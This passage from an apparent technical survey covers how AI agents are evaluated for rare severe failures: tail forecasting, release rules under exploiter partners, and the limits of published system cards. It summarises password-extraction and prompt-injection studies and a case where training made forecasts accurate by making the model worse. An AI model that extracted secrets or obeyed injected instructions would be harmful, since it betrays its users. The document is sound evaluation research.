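*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting from estimating the probability of one particular event. A forecaster gives each test input a risk score for how close the system came to failing, then extrapolates from the highest scores. Suppose one input in ten scores above 20, one in a hundred above 30, and one in a thousand above 40. If the pattern continues, one in a million scores above 70. The tester never has to cause a severe failure, which could itself be dangerous.

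*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested a forecast of this type on toxic prompts from real users, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models tested. In one of the worse examples, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast.

This error can occur when the test is missing a rare kind of input. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts that tried to extract a password from a model. About three in a thousand were especially strong attacks, which a computer had optimised against that model. A random test set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87 per cent of the time, while a set of 891, representing use after release, nearly always contains at least one. The line through the ordinary prompts does not predict them. Drawing the test only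 from the mildest attacks raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its failures follow the line. This cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and 14-fold in a grid game with rare traps. A gentler form of training cut the error on the toxic prompts 3.2-fold. However, a forecast can also become accurate because the model gets worse. When they left out a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A release decision therefore needs a limit on the forecast risk as well as evidence that the forecast is accurate.

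### What each rule can approve or reject

The three-agent table shows how a pass mark can go wrong under each rule. Suppose one partner in a thousand is an exploiter, and agent A now loses 5,000 points to it instead of scoring 10. A averages 95 with everyone else, so its overall average is

$$0.999\times 95-0.001\times 5{,}000\approx 89.9.$$

B averages 50 and C averages 75. A pass mark of 80 would approve A and reject B and C, which never fail severely. A test with 59 random partners would probably not reveal A's severe failures, since it has only a 5.7 per cent chance of including an exploiter.

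A minimum worst-case score can err in the opposite direction. With the original scores, a minimum of 20 rejects A and approves B and C. If the partner set includes a hopeless partner, like the one who blocks the serving point in Overcooked, no agent can pass, and the developer has to drop that partner or lower the minimum. If they lower it to zero, A passes with its score of 10.

A release rule based on regret can approve an agent that is unsafe in absolute terms, because regret measures only the distance from a benchmark. Suppose all three agents lose badly to the exploiter, with scores of −500 for A, −490 for B and −495 for C. A's largest regret is then 10, the smallest of the three. Adding "release nothing" as a fourth candidate, with a score of zero for every partner, raises A's regret with the exploiter to 500. But the largest regret from releasing nothing is 100, the value lost with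 an ordinary partner, so minimax regret would now select releasing nothing even if only one partner in a million were an exploiter.

It is safer to set an absolute limit on severe failures and use another measure to choose among the agents that meet it. READY does this by treating the success rate and any tail limit as conditions, then selecting by cost among the options that satisfy them. The limit can specify how often a severe failure may occur. If the developer will accept severe failures with one partner in a thousand, the agent must be tested with 2,995 independent partners and have no severe failures.

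### Partners who respond to the release

All these calculations treat the partner distribution as fixed, but the choice of agent can change it. Exploiters look for agents they can profit from, and other people stop using a product known for fraud. The developer therefore needs to compare agents by $U(\pi,\beta_\pi)$, where $\beta_\pi$ is the distribution of partners that agent $\pi$ attracts after release. But a test before release measures $U(\pi,\beta)$ with the same $\beta$ for every agent.

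Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a month and exploiters start 1,000 of them. After A is released, exploiters share their methods and start 8,000 conversations, while everyone else's fall from 9,000 to 4,000. C attracts fewer exploiters, who start 3,000 conversations against 7,000 from others. B gives them so little that nothing changes. With the original scores from the three-agent table, the averages are:

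| Agent | Average in the test | Exploiters' share after release | Average in use | Average predicted from A's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.5 | 67% | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| B | 49.0 | 10% | 49.0 | 43.3 |
| C | 70.0 | 30% | 60.0 | 41.7 |

A scores best on the test but does worst in use. If the developer then chooses a replacement by weighting partners by how often they appear in A's logs, B scores best. C would do better than either, because most of the exploiters in the logs came for A's weaknesses and would not stay for C. The average also understates the harm from A, since the number of conversations with exploiters has risen eightfold.

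B's worst-case score of 40 doesn't depend on how many exploiters arrive, which is an advantage of maximin when partners can choose the agent. But exploiters can invent new tactics, and these lower the scores themselves. A confidence limit based on 299 partners applies only to the partners and methods that existed when the tester drew the sample.

Chatrath and colleagues therefore tie each approval to a specific version of the agent and a specific population. If only the target changes, the developer can recalculate from the old results, but a material change in the agent, its tools or its population requires new runs. They leave open how to monitor for such changes. One option is to regularly review conversations with a fresh random sample of 299 users, although this will miss users who have left in frustration. A small trial release also provides some evidence, but it may attract few exploiters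 because there is little to gain from an agent that few people use.

### What developers report

Published safety tests of agents concentrate on hostile people and hostile content. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers malicious requests, covert influence campaigns and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared, and the highest rate of helping with harmless or dual-use security tasks. Anthropic reported results in the same three areas for Claude Mythos 5.1. These tests cover only one part of the set of possible partners. A success rate against prompt injection is also an average over a benchmark's attacks, so it poorly predicts how an agent will perform against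 attackers who search for the most effective attack.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The team compared them with agents that worked in parallel without coordinating. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, so the comparison shows only how one developer's agents work together. To support a claim about strangers' agents, a report would have to state which other agents took part, how the testers chose them, how many were independent, and how low the scores fell with each.

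Pass marks are often missing as well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that readers cannot tell what result would have crossed it.

When a number exists, the release decision can depend on whether the rule uses the estimate or a confidence limit. The Opus 5.5 card reported that Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development work. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by the evaluator METR that AI had sped up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. If the limit is a doubling, the central estimate is just below it, but a rule like READY's would use the upper end of the range, which exceeds the limit, and so would not allow approval.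 Anthropic decided not to trigger the relevant threshold for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz disputes.
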